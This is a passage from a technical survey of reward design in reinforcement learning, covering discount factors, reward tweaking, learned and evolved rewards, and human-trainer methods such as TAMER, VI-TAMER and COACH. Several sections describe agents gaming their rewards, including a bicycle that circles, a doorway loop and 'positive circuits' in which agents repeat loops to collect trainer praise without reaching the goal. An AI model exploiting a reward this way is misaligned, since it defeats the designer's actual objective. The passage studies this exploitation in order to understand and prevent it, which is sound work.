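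Sowerby and colleagues also computed a separate reward for each of many values of γₛ between 0 and 1, then trained agents on the grid for 10,000 steps with each reward. Learning was fastest at an intermediate value. They suspect that a moderate restriction on the problem acts as a form of regularization, keeping the agent from fitting noise in its limited experience. The shrinking gap may be another reason the lowest values did worse.

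### Whether small gaps are the obstacle

The threshold of 0.01 rests on the common belief that small action gaps make learning hard. An earlier experiment in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) casts doubt on that belief. It used a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends, in which going left is the best policy at every discount factor. Some learners kept a separate estimate for each state. Others shared estimates across groups of two, three or five neighbouring states, as a neural network shares what it learns between similar states.

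The learners with separate estimates did well at all discount factors. Those with shared estimates failed abruptly below a certain discount factor, which was higher for wider groups. To test whether small gaps caused the failure, van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger. Performance hardly changed. It also changed little when they added 100 to all action values, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values.

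They concluded that the problem came from gaps of very different sizes in different states. At a low discount factor, the gaps near the reward are far larger than those far from it, and when a learner shares estimates between states, errors in the large values overwhelm the small ones. They therefore had the agent learn the logarithm of each value. When a value shrinks by the same factor with every step away from the reward, its logarithm falls by equal amounts, so the gaps become similar in size. This change to the learning rule made much lower discount factors workable without any new reward.

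This suggests that the small gap may not be what slowed down the agents with the goal reward on Sowerby and colleagues' chain, since those agents also kept a separate estimate for every state. But van Seijen and colleagues updated every state and action in turn, while Sowerby and colleagues' agents had to find the goal by themselves. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that this search can take exponentially long with a goal reward when all estimates start at zero, because all actions look equally good until the agent first reaches the goal. With a step penalty, every action the agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps moving to new places, and the time it needs grows only with the square of the number of states. Part of the advantage of step penalties therefore comes from better exploration.

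### Reward tweaking

Sowerby and colleagues measure how low the discount factor can go with a new reward. Tessler and Mannor start with the task's existing reward and define its critical discount factor as the lowest value at and above which maximizing the discounted return also maximizes the undiscounted total. For discount factors below it, they look for a replacement reward that restores the right behaviour, a method they call reward tweaking.

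If the designer knows the optimal value function for the undiscounted task, a formula gives such a reward. It adds to the reward of each state

(1−γ) × the expected value V* of the next state under the optimal policy.

This term is almost the same as the remainder that potential-based shaping with the task discount leaves when V* is the potential. With this reward, each state's value at discount factor γ equals its undiscounted value, so an agent with that discount factor prefers the same next states as a far-sighted agent.

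Tessler and Mannor tried the formula on a grid where the agent has to reach the wall on the right. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step in a puddle in the middle gives −0.5. A far-sighted agent crosses the grid with a total reward of −6.5, while an agent with a discount factor below the critical value of about 0.7 stays in the puddle and ends with −11. The replacement rewards for low discount factors rise square by square towards the wall, so an agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the highest reward reaches the wall.

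In a larger task V* is unknown, so the program has to learn the reward from the agent's experience. It repeatedly compares pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjusts the new reward so that the stretch that earned the higher undiscounted total also has the higher discounted sum. The agent trains on this reward while the program is still learning it. Tessler and Mannor tested the method on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, over episodes of 1,000 steps. The scores below are averages over five runs, measured with the original reward and without discounting.

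| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

When the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.97, the agent with the original reward lost almost four fifths of its score, while the agent with the learned reward lost a third. At 0.95 and below, both did badly. According to the formula, a suitable reward exists there too, but the program did not find it reliably, and results varied widely between runs. This may be partly because the program compared stretches of at most 100 steps, to save computing time. The method also did not help at a discount factor of 1, where training becomes unstable and both agents scored below 1,500.

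### Informativeness over several horizons

The subjective discount is a single cut-off, whereas *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) scores a reward function over a set of horizons. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, follows the target policy afterwards, and counts rewards only up to h steps ahead. The h-step gap, δₕ(s,a), is how much more reward the target action earns than a by this count. At h = 0 the count includes only the immediate reward, and with no limit on h it includes all later rewards too.

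Next, let δ*(s,a) be the full gap under the original reward, with no limit on the horizon. The informativeness of a new reward is

I = the sum of −max(0, δ*(s,a) − δₕ(s,a)),

taken over all states, all wrong actions and all the horizons of interest. Each term measures how far the gap that is visible within h steps falls short of the full one. The highest possible score is 0. Shaping with V* as the potential reaches it, because every wrong action then costs its full disadvantage at once.

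Such a reward assigns a number to almost every state, but Devidze wanted rewards that people could read. His program can therefore reward only a few states besides the goal. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the state that raises informativeness most. Further constraints ensure that any policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one.

One experiment used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. At each step, there was a 10% chance that the agent made a random other move instead of the one it chose. The table shows how many episodes a Q-learning agent needed to reach 95% of the best expected reward.

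| Reward | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | −0.156 | 20,570 |
| Program's choice, 3 extra states | 4 | −0.084 | 1,514 |
| Program's choice, 5 extra states | 6 | −0.071 | 822 |
| Program's choice, all states | 49 | 0 | 90 |
| Shaping with V* | 49 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 hand-picked states, program's rewards | 6 | −0.107 | 14,252 |
| 5 hand-picked states, rewards of +1 and −1 | 6 | −0.112 | never |

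Three well-chosen states cut the training time by more than 90%, and the program found the doorways between the rooms without help. Ranking the rewards by informativeness score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by learning time, but two rewards with a perfect score differ in learning time by a factor of six.

The rewards in the last row fail for the same reason that the bicycle rode in circles. The designer gave +1 for the correct move at each of the hand-picked states, so an agent can go through a doorway, step back and go through again, earning 1 every two steps. Ignoring slips, the discounted total is 1/(1−0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the goal is worth. When the program set the rewards for the same five states, they no longer misled the agent, but they helped much less than rewards at the five states the program chose.

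### What the designer must already know

The reduction in lookahead comes from information that someone has before training starts or gathers during it. Sowerby and colleagues' program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy in every state. That policy is simply "go right" for the chain, but for the grid someone must already have solved the task. Devidze assumes a teacher who has the same model of the environment and first computes the optimal values, V*, under the original reward. Such a teacher could use V* for shaping and get faster learning than any sparse reward allows. Devidze accepts slower learning because readable rewards matter in some uses, such as educational games with human learners.

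Tessler and Mannor's formula also needs V*, but their learned version works from the original reward and recorded behaviour, without a policy or a model to start from. The argument that it eventually finds the best policy depends on the agent continuing to try every possible course of action. The comparisons use experience that the agent collects anyway, but they take much more computing. A designer can reuse a good learned reward to train other agents at a low discount factor.

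Each of these rewards is fitted to a particular environment, but *Tiered Reward* (2022) proposes a class of rewards that a designer can specify without such fitting. These rewards provably lead to Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning that no other policy does better in one respect without doing worse in another. Agents learned quickly with them in tests, but there is no proof yet that they speed up learning in general, and numerical problems arise as the number of tiers grows.

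## Rewards tuned for agents that cannot plan far

A designer who knows neither the target policy nor the optimal values can still compare rewards by letting an agent learn with each one and measuring how well the agent does. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalized this as the optimal reward problem.

The designer has a measure of success F, which assigns a number to the whole history h of an agent's life. The agent A doesn't maximize F. It learns from a reward r, which the designer picks from a set R of candidates, and it lives in an environment M that may differ from one life to the next. The optimal reward is

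r* = the r in R with the highest E[F(h)],

where h is the history that results when agent A learns with reward r in environment M. The expectation averages over the possible environments and over chance events during a life. If R includes the designer's own objective, r* scores at least as well on average.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an optimal reward may change it. The policy that maximizes an optimal reward may even score badly on F, as long as the limited agent using that reward behaves well. A reward that is optimal for one agent can therefore be a poor choice for another in the same environment.

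### Foraging with a limited planning depth

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) study agents with limits on planning, perception or their model of the world. They conjecture that an agent without such limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, so the bird can change rows only in the left column. A worm lies at the right end of one row, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two rows. The bird always sees where the worm is. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm, and the measure of success is the average reward per step.

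The bird learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan d steps ahead:

Q_d(s,a) = expected value of [r + γ × the largest Q_(d−1)(s′,b) over all actions b], with Q₀ = 0.

The discount factor is 0.99, but the bird ignores rewards beyond the last step it plans. The longest trip to a worm takes six moves. The bird then has to eat, and the reward comes one step later, so the bird needs a planning depth of eight to connect its first move with the worm. With a shallower plan, it sometimes finds no reward within reach and moves at random.

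Sorg and colleagues let the agent's reward combine two features. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten. The second is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This second feature is 0 for an action the bird took there one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, so it encourages the bird to sweep through the corridors until a worm comes within range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, a program searched for the best weights on the two features, scoring each candidate by the worms eaten in 10,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues then tested the winner in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

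At depth 0, the bird ignores all rewards and moves at random, so tuning made no difference. At depth 8 and above, the designer's own reward already led to the best behaviour. At depths in between, tuning the reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits on the agent, with tuning helping most somewhere between an agent that has no limits and one that can't use a reward at all.

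Three further experiments let the bird plan to unlimited depth but limited it in other ways. In one, it saw the worm only when standing on it. In another, its location sensor couldn't distinguish between two squares in a dark room that lay between it and the food. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model couldn't represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. In the last two, the reward included a penalty for places where the model had recently made errors.

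| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Designer's reward | 0.01 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Tuned reward | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Reward tuned for the other of the last two worlds | – | 89.6 | 78.2 |
| Near-optimal agent for comparison | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In the world with the hidden worm, the bird that learned from the designer's reward ate far less than one that moved at random. The best reward in that world weighted the recency feature at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. In the other two worlds, the tuned rewards taught the bird to take the long way round. The reward tuned for the dark room worked almost as well with the fan, and vice versa, because avoiding places the bird predicts badly is useful in both. All these agents had a high discount factor and no limit on planning depth, so a lack of foresight is only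 one reason an agent may need a more informative reward.

### Planning depth and the discount factor

A limited planning depth removes every reward beyond a certain step, while a low discount factor gives distant rewards a small weight. In the maze with four junctions, a wrong turn gives 0.3 and the goal gives 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 that plans three steps ahead takes the 0.3 at the first junction, because the goal's reward takes four steps to collect and so doesn't enter its calculation. Raising the goal's reward to a million wouldn't change that choice. Without a depth limit, a large enough increase would make the agent head for the goal at any discount factor above 0.

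With a depth of four, the goal is worth 0.97 at the first junction, so the agent turns correctly whether a wrong turn gives 0.05, 0.3 or 0.9. The agent needs the same depth in all three cases, but it needs a higher discount factor when the reward for a wrong turn is larger.

The bird's corridors contain no smaller, nearer reward to draw it away from the worm, so an agent that calculated exactly and had no depth limit would go straight to the worm at any discount factor above 0. Sorg and colleagues' results therefore can't be used to predict how an agent with a low discount factor would do in the same corridors.

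An agent with a planning depth of one chooses exactly as an agent with a discount factor of zero does, because both consider only the immediate reward. A depth of zero has no equivalent discount factor, because every agent with a discount factor counts its present reward. So although changing the reward doesn't help at depth zero, a suitable reward can produce any deterministic behaviour at γ = 0. The bird with a depth of one gained less than it could have because neither of the two features indicated the worm's direction. It would have foraged perfectly if it had been rewarded for eating the worm and for every step that shortened the route to it.

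The advantage A* works as a reward at every planning depth of one or more, for the same reason that it works at every discount factor. The gain from a new reward also disappears as either the planning depth or the discount factor increases.

### Evolution as the designer

In the optimal reward problem, evolution can take the designer's place. F becomes reproductive success, and r becomes what an animal finds pleasant or painful from birth. Singh, Lewis and colleagues develop the framework in these terms in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

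Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake rather than only about having offspring. They answer that the relevant information comes from two places. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, while the individual knows where the food is.

Singh and colleagues found the same division in a simulation. An agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners stay the same during a life but differ between lives. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

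Researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward, which depends only on hunger, also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent neglected food. The agents learned with a discount factor of 0.99, so they could have discovered the value of water from a reward based on hunger alone. The built-in penalty saved them time, but they still had to learn which corner held the water.

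An inborn reward can also contain much more than this. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population whose members inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scores the agent's current situation and never changes during its life. The action network chooses what to do and learns from the scores. After each step, the agent receives

E(new situation) − E(old situation),

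where E is the output of the evaluation network. This is the formula for potential-based shaping at a discount factor of 1, with E as the potential and no other reward. Each difference adjusts only the action that the agent has just taken, so the agent learns myopically. Any foresight in its learning has to come from the inherited network. Singh and colleagues point out that this simulation evolves what other agents learn as a value function, whereas in their own the agent inherits a reward and learns the values itself.

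Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved were more successful than those that did only one. But they published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each version. Their agents eat plants, avoid carnivores and can hide in trees. The agents used neural networks in one set of versions and short lists of adjustable if-then rules in another. The table gives the average number of steps until the whole population had died, with trials stopped at 2,000 steps.

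| Version | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best with both designs, but neural agents that did both survived only 6% longer than those that learned without inheriting anything. Neural agents that evolved without learning did slightly worse than agents that moved at random, which survived for 864 steps. The limit of 2,000 steps may have given evolution too little time to produce a good evaluation. The trials agree with the direction of the original result, but they give only weak support to the idea that an evolved evaluation greatly improves learning.

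Evolved rewards can also become outdated. People enjoy sweet food without having to learn that sugar contains energy, and this helped their ancestors when sugar was scarce. Where sugar is cheap and plentiful, the same pleasure leads many people to eat more than is good for them. The inborn reward responds to taste rather than the food's effect on survival, and a person's experience of the consequences doesn't change it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, treats this rigidity as a general weakness of fixed rewards and tests an alternative in simulation. In the 2024 simulation study *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, agents pass on slightly altered reward functions to their offspring, so the rewards that evolve under different conditions can be compared.

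### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

Singh and colleagues could try every candidate because their rewards consisted of four numbers. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the four numbers with a neural network that reads the agent's whole history and outputs a reward. The agent starts each simulated lifetime with a random policy and a new task, so only the reward network carries knowledge from one life to the next. The agent trains on the network's reward. The program estimates how a small change to the network would have changed the agent's learning, and therefore the real reward the agent earned over the rest of its life. It then adjusts the network to increase that real reward.

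A lifetime consists of many episodes, and the agent maximizes its return within each episode separately. In one task, an episode ends as soon as the agent touches one of three objects. Object A has a value between −1 and 1, B's value is never above 0, and C's is between 0 and 0.5. These values stay the same for a lifetime of 50 episodes. Trying A may lower the return in the current episode but can improve all the later ones, which the agent doesn't consider when it maximizes the current return. The learned reward compensated for this by leading the agent to A and C in the first episodes, then to whichever had turned out better. It also discouraged the agent from touching B.

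Other tasks required different knowledge. Where the agent had to find a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then only to return there. In a task with a key and three locked boxes, the key was worth nothing, and agents with the original reward never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward learned to fetch the key first. When the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes, the learned reward for the object the agent currently preferred turned negative a few episodes before the swap. This weakened the agent's habit, so it adapted faster.

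The reward network needed memory and did poorly when it saw only the present step. In all three tasks with objects or boxes, it also did better when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the return from the whole lifetime than when they trained it on separate episodes. They kept the agent's discount factor at 0.9 and the lifetime discount factor at 0.99 throughout, so the experiments don't show how the learned reward would change for a more short-sighted agent.

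Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy. They describe a reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. Both policy methods did well from the first episode, while an agent with an inherited reward has to start from random behaviour. One of them also performed better than the learned reward when conditions stayed the same. The reward had the advantage when the agent changed. It still worked after the experimenters reversed the directions of the movement actions, added diagonal moves or switched to another learning algorithm. The inherited policies did poorly when the directions were reversed.

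This flexibility depends on how the reward is built. The learned reward scores changes in the agent's state, whatever action produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction scores the actions themselves, so it would reward the wrong actions if "left" started moving the agent right. At γ = 0, a reward that encodes a complete policy by scoring actions is no more flexible than the policy.

### When inborn knowledge beats learning

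Finding a good reward by trial takes a great deal of experience. Testing each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 candidates for just one life takes 243 million steps. Zheng and colleagues used roughly half a billion steps to train the reward for the hidden goal, judging by the settings they list, while a single lifetime lasts at most 20,000. A designer with one long-lived agent would usually do better to let it learn. The search is worthwhile if many agents will use the reward and each lives too briefly to learn the same thing alone. If lives are very short, an inborn policy is better still, because a reward takes effect only through learning. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, avoid separate trial lives by adjusting the reward while the agent is using it.

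Past lives are useful only if they resemble future ones. In the simulation with hunger and thirst, a bonus for going to one corner would lead to water in only a quarter of lives, whereas a penalty for thirst is useful in all of them. The environment can change, since Zheng and colleagues' reward prepared the agent for a regularly scheduled change. But the designer, or evolution, can't build an irregular change into the reward beforehand, so the agent has to learn about it when it happens.

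Inborn knowledge is most useful where mistakes do the most harm. An agent that learns only from outcomes must meet a predator to learn that predators are dangerous, and if the first meeting kills it, it learns nothing. Selection can still favor avoidance, because the survivors' offspring inherit whatever kept their parents away. In Ackley and Littman's world, an agent whose evaluation network gives a low score to a nearby carnivore receives a negative reward as soon as it moves closer, before it is bitten.

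## People who train agents by pressing reward keys

A person who watches an agent learn can respond to what it does during its life, which an inborn reward can't. The person needs no model of the task and no programming skill. In most of the experiments below, the person presses one key to reward the agent and another to punish it.

### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system based on the idea that a human trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad place knows that it will cause trouble many moves later and can punish the move immediately. The agent then doesn't have to work out which of its past actions led to a much later result.

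TAMER learns in three steps:

1. It matches each key press to the action that the trainer was probably reacting to. In Tetris the agent acts less than once a second, so the match is easy. In faster tasks, the program spreads the press over the actions of the last fraction of a second, allowing for human reaction time.
2. It treats the press as a label for that state and action, and adjusts a model of the trainer's reward, Ĥ(s,a), to predict it. This is ordinary supervised learning. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
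3. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The agent never adds up future rewards, so its discount factor is 0. It picks the action with the highest Ĥ, its prediction of the trainer's reward, just as an agent that knew the optimal values would pick the action with the highest Q*. It doesn't try random actions, because punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action's prediction is higher. This way of finding good actions fails only if the trainer doesn't know about a good action or can't judge it.

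Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Knox and Stone compared the results with published results for programs that learn without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

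The trainers' foresight helped the agents learn very quickly at first, but it also limited how well they could eventually play. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better.

Another 19 people trained agents on mountain car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. Over 20 attempts, their agents needed fewer steps in total than either of two tuned versions of a standard learning algorithm. Trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the others.

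### What a trainer can convey

Researchers had tended to use lower discount factors when people gave the reward, though nobody had pointed this out, and TAMER was the extreme case. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone compared the discount factors of earlier systems that had human trainers, asking for some of the values by email. Researchers rarely use a discount factor below 0.9 with a programmed reward. With human trainers, researchers had used 0.7 for a program in an online chat world, 0.75 in two other systems and 0.9 in two more.

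One group, which trained the controller of a prosthetic arm, had used a discount factor of 0.99. But the controller acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and had a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The effective horizon was 100 steps, or half a second.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe what a trainer can convey at each extreme of the discount factor. With a discount factor of 1, the trainer can reward the agent for reaching the goal, for each correct step, or for a mixture of the two. An agent that has learned the goal may find a better route than the trainer knows. If something blocks that route, the agent can look for another, because the goal is still the same.

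With a discount factor of 0, the agent only has to solve a supervised learning problem, which is much easier and has more mature tools. But the reward can then convey only a policy, not the goal behind it, and the trainer is "forced to micromanage the agent's behavior".

Knox and Stone therefore looked for the discount factor that suits the rewards people naturally give, rather than assuming that trainers would adapt their rewards to whatever discount factor the designer chose.

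### Positive circuits

People tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from the 19 mountain-car trainers and from 27 people who had trained Tetris agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave mostly positive reward. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers rewarded more often than they punished in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst.

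A far-sighted agent can exploit this generosity. If a loop through the task earns more reward than punishment, the agent can keep repeating it, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Its return is infinite with a discount factor of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

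Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent earns no more reward. Suppose the agent also earns 0.5 for each step on the way to the goal. It then goes there only if the last step earns more than staying in the loop forever, which is worth 0.5/(1−γ). This threshold is 0.5 at γ = 0, about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. If each key press counts as 1, a trainer would need more than 50 presses for that single step at γ = 0.99.

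To test this, Knox and Stone took the 19 reward models that TAMER had learned from the mountain-car trainers and gave each one to a standard reinforcement learning agent. They varied the discount factor and let the agent practise for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the time allowed with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it never did with 18 of them. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and each was repeating a loop.

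However, the trainers had given this feedback to agents with a discount factor of 0. They may have learned to reward each step separately because those agents responded to nothing else. If they had trained a far-sighted agent, they might have given rewards that suited it.

### Training with the discount factor in place

Knox and Stone answered this objection with a second study, in which each trainer worked with an agent that already used the discount factor being tested. Participants recruited online had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the frog moved about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers decided for themselves what to reward.

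A new algorithm, VI-TAMER, controlled the frog. Like TAMER, it learns a model of the trainer's reward, but it then uses the model to plan. It has the map, and it applies the recursion for V* to every square about 40 times per move. The frog's behaviour is therefore nearly optimal for the reward it has learned so far. If the frog fails to find the water, the cause is the combination of reward and discount factor, not slow learning.

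Training stopped after the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The 42 trainers were divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The share of frogs that reached the water all five times fell steadily as the discount factor rose. It was significantly lower at 0.9 and at 1 than at 0, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance.

The trainers adapted to the frog's discount factor, but not enough. All ten who worked with a myopic frog gave more reward than punishment, while most of those whose frog had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the frog barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At each discount factor, the frogs that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the others.

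After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. The article's preview of its results gives 86.6%, which doesn't match these counts. Half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit, as did all ten trainers of myopic frogs. The myopic frogs did best because myopic learning doesn't favor such circuits.

### Sending the agent back to the start

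The loop is attractive only because reaching the goal ends the episode. In a third study, Knox and Stone removed the ending. When the frog reached the water, it returned to the start, and it planned as if this were one more move in a task that never ends. They first reported this study in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. A trainer who is equally generous at every step therefore does no harm. The route from the start to the water has become a circuit, and a far-sighted frog follows it if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

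This time 107 trainers took part. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 frogs reached the water five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Only the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close to statistical significance. The results at 0 and 0.7 were similar to those at 0.9 and 0.99, so a high discount factor no longer prevented success, but it didn't clearly make success more likely. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time an agent had learned successfully from human reward while looking far ahead.

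They then tested whether the successful frogs had learned the goal or only the path. In the first test, a frog started from each of ten squares off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited, and had 100 steps to find the water. Frogs with higher discount factors succeeded more often. At 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten squares. Knox and Stone note that the frogs may have had different amounts of experience with these squares during training, which could explain part of the difference.

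In the second test, an obstacle two squares below the water blocked the shortest route. The experimenters set the reward for moving into the blocked square to zero, since no trainer had given feedback on that move. Nine of the 19 frogs with a discount factor of 0.99 found a way round within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

Knox and Stone take both results as support for the idea that a high discount factor helps an agent learn the goal itself. Rewards for following the route could also explain both results. Suppose a trainer gave +1 for every step along the route, −1 for every other step and no extra reward at the water, which is close to how some trainers described their strategy. Reaching the water returns the frog to the start, where it can earn the rewards for the route again. A far-sighted frog with a map would then head for the water from unfamiliar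 squares, and would accept a short detour to get there, although its trainer had conveyed only the path. On either explanation, the far-sighted frogs coped with situations for which they had received no feedback. A myopic agent can do that only if its model happens to generalize from nearby squares.

### Local updates and a failure state

VI-TAMER can update its estimate for every square 40 times per move because there are only 30 squares. In larger tasks, an agent usually updates its estimates mainly for states near its current one. Knox and Stone built a version of the frog that does this by simulating sequences of 40 moves from its current square. Both versions had a discount factor of 0.99 and played the endless game.

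The frog with local updates took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the frog that updated every square. It was also much less likely to reach the water ten times within 450 steps. The probable reason is again that trainers give mostly positive rewards. Because all estimates start at zero, places the frog has visited look better than places it hasn't, the opposite of what happens with a step penalty. The problem sustains itself because a trainer can't reward moves near the water until the frog goes there.

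With local updates, sending the frog back to the start was no longer clearly better than ending the episode. In mountain car, however, with the same 19 recorded reward models and an algorithm that also updates locally, the endless version outperformed the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. Even so, performance was best at 0.7, where it was not significantly better than at 0, and it was especially poor above 0.9.

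A designer could prevent positive circuits in the episodic task by counting all feedback as negative, so that the agent hurries to end the episode, but this works only if every ending is good. To study a task with a bad ending, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water. With the pit there, a trainer who punishes every move teaches the frog to jump into it.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best performer was again the frog that updated every square and played the endless game. It outperformed both its episodic counterpart and the locally updating frog in the endless game in all six statistical comparisons, four of which were significant at the 5% level. In the episodic game, the locally updating frog reached the water ten times more often than the frog that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that the locally updating frog, as the weaker planner, was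 less likely to find the positive circuits in its reward.

They recommend a low discount factor for current applications, where local updates are probably unavoidable. For research, they recommend high discount factors in tasks that the agent experiences as endless, because they expect larger gains from agents that learn goals.

### Feedback that depends on current behaviour

TAMER and VI-TAMER both assume that a trainer has a more or less fixed opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this is wrong. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each trainer learned beforehand whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took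 a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each trainer watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog behaved according to its description on the first two walks. On the third, every dog took the detour, so all trainers saw the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Average rating of the same step on the third |
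|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage, but one that compares an action with the agent's present policy π instead of with the best action:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

Here Q^π and V^π are the expected returns if the agent follows π from then on. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent always takes the worst, V^π is 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best, V^π is 3 and the middle action's advantage is −1. The advantage of the best action falls from +2 to 0 as the agent adopts it, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

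The fit with the dog experiment is approximate. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has neither improved nor got worse, so the advantage of its first step is about zero, but trainers gave that step −18.3 on average. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It doesn't predict the trainer's reward at all. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the settings θ that determine the agent's policy by

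α × f × ∇ log π(s,a),

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction in which θ has to change to make action a more likely. Praise therefore always strengthens the action and punishment always weakens it. If f equals A^π on average, this update leads to a policy with a discounted return that no small change can improve. The agent needs no estimate of future reward and no discount factor of its own, since the trainer's judgement of Q^π already contains both.

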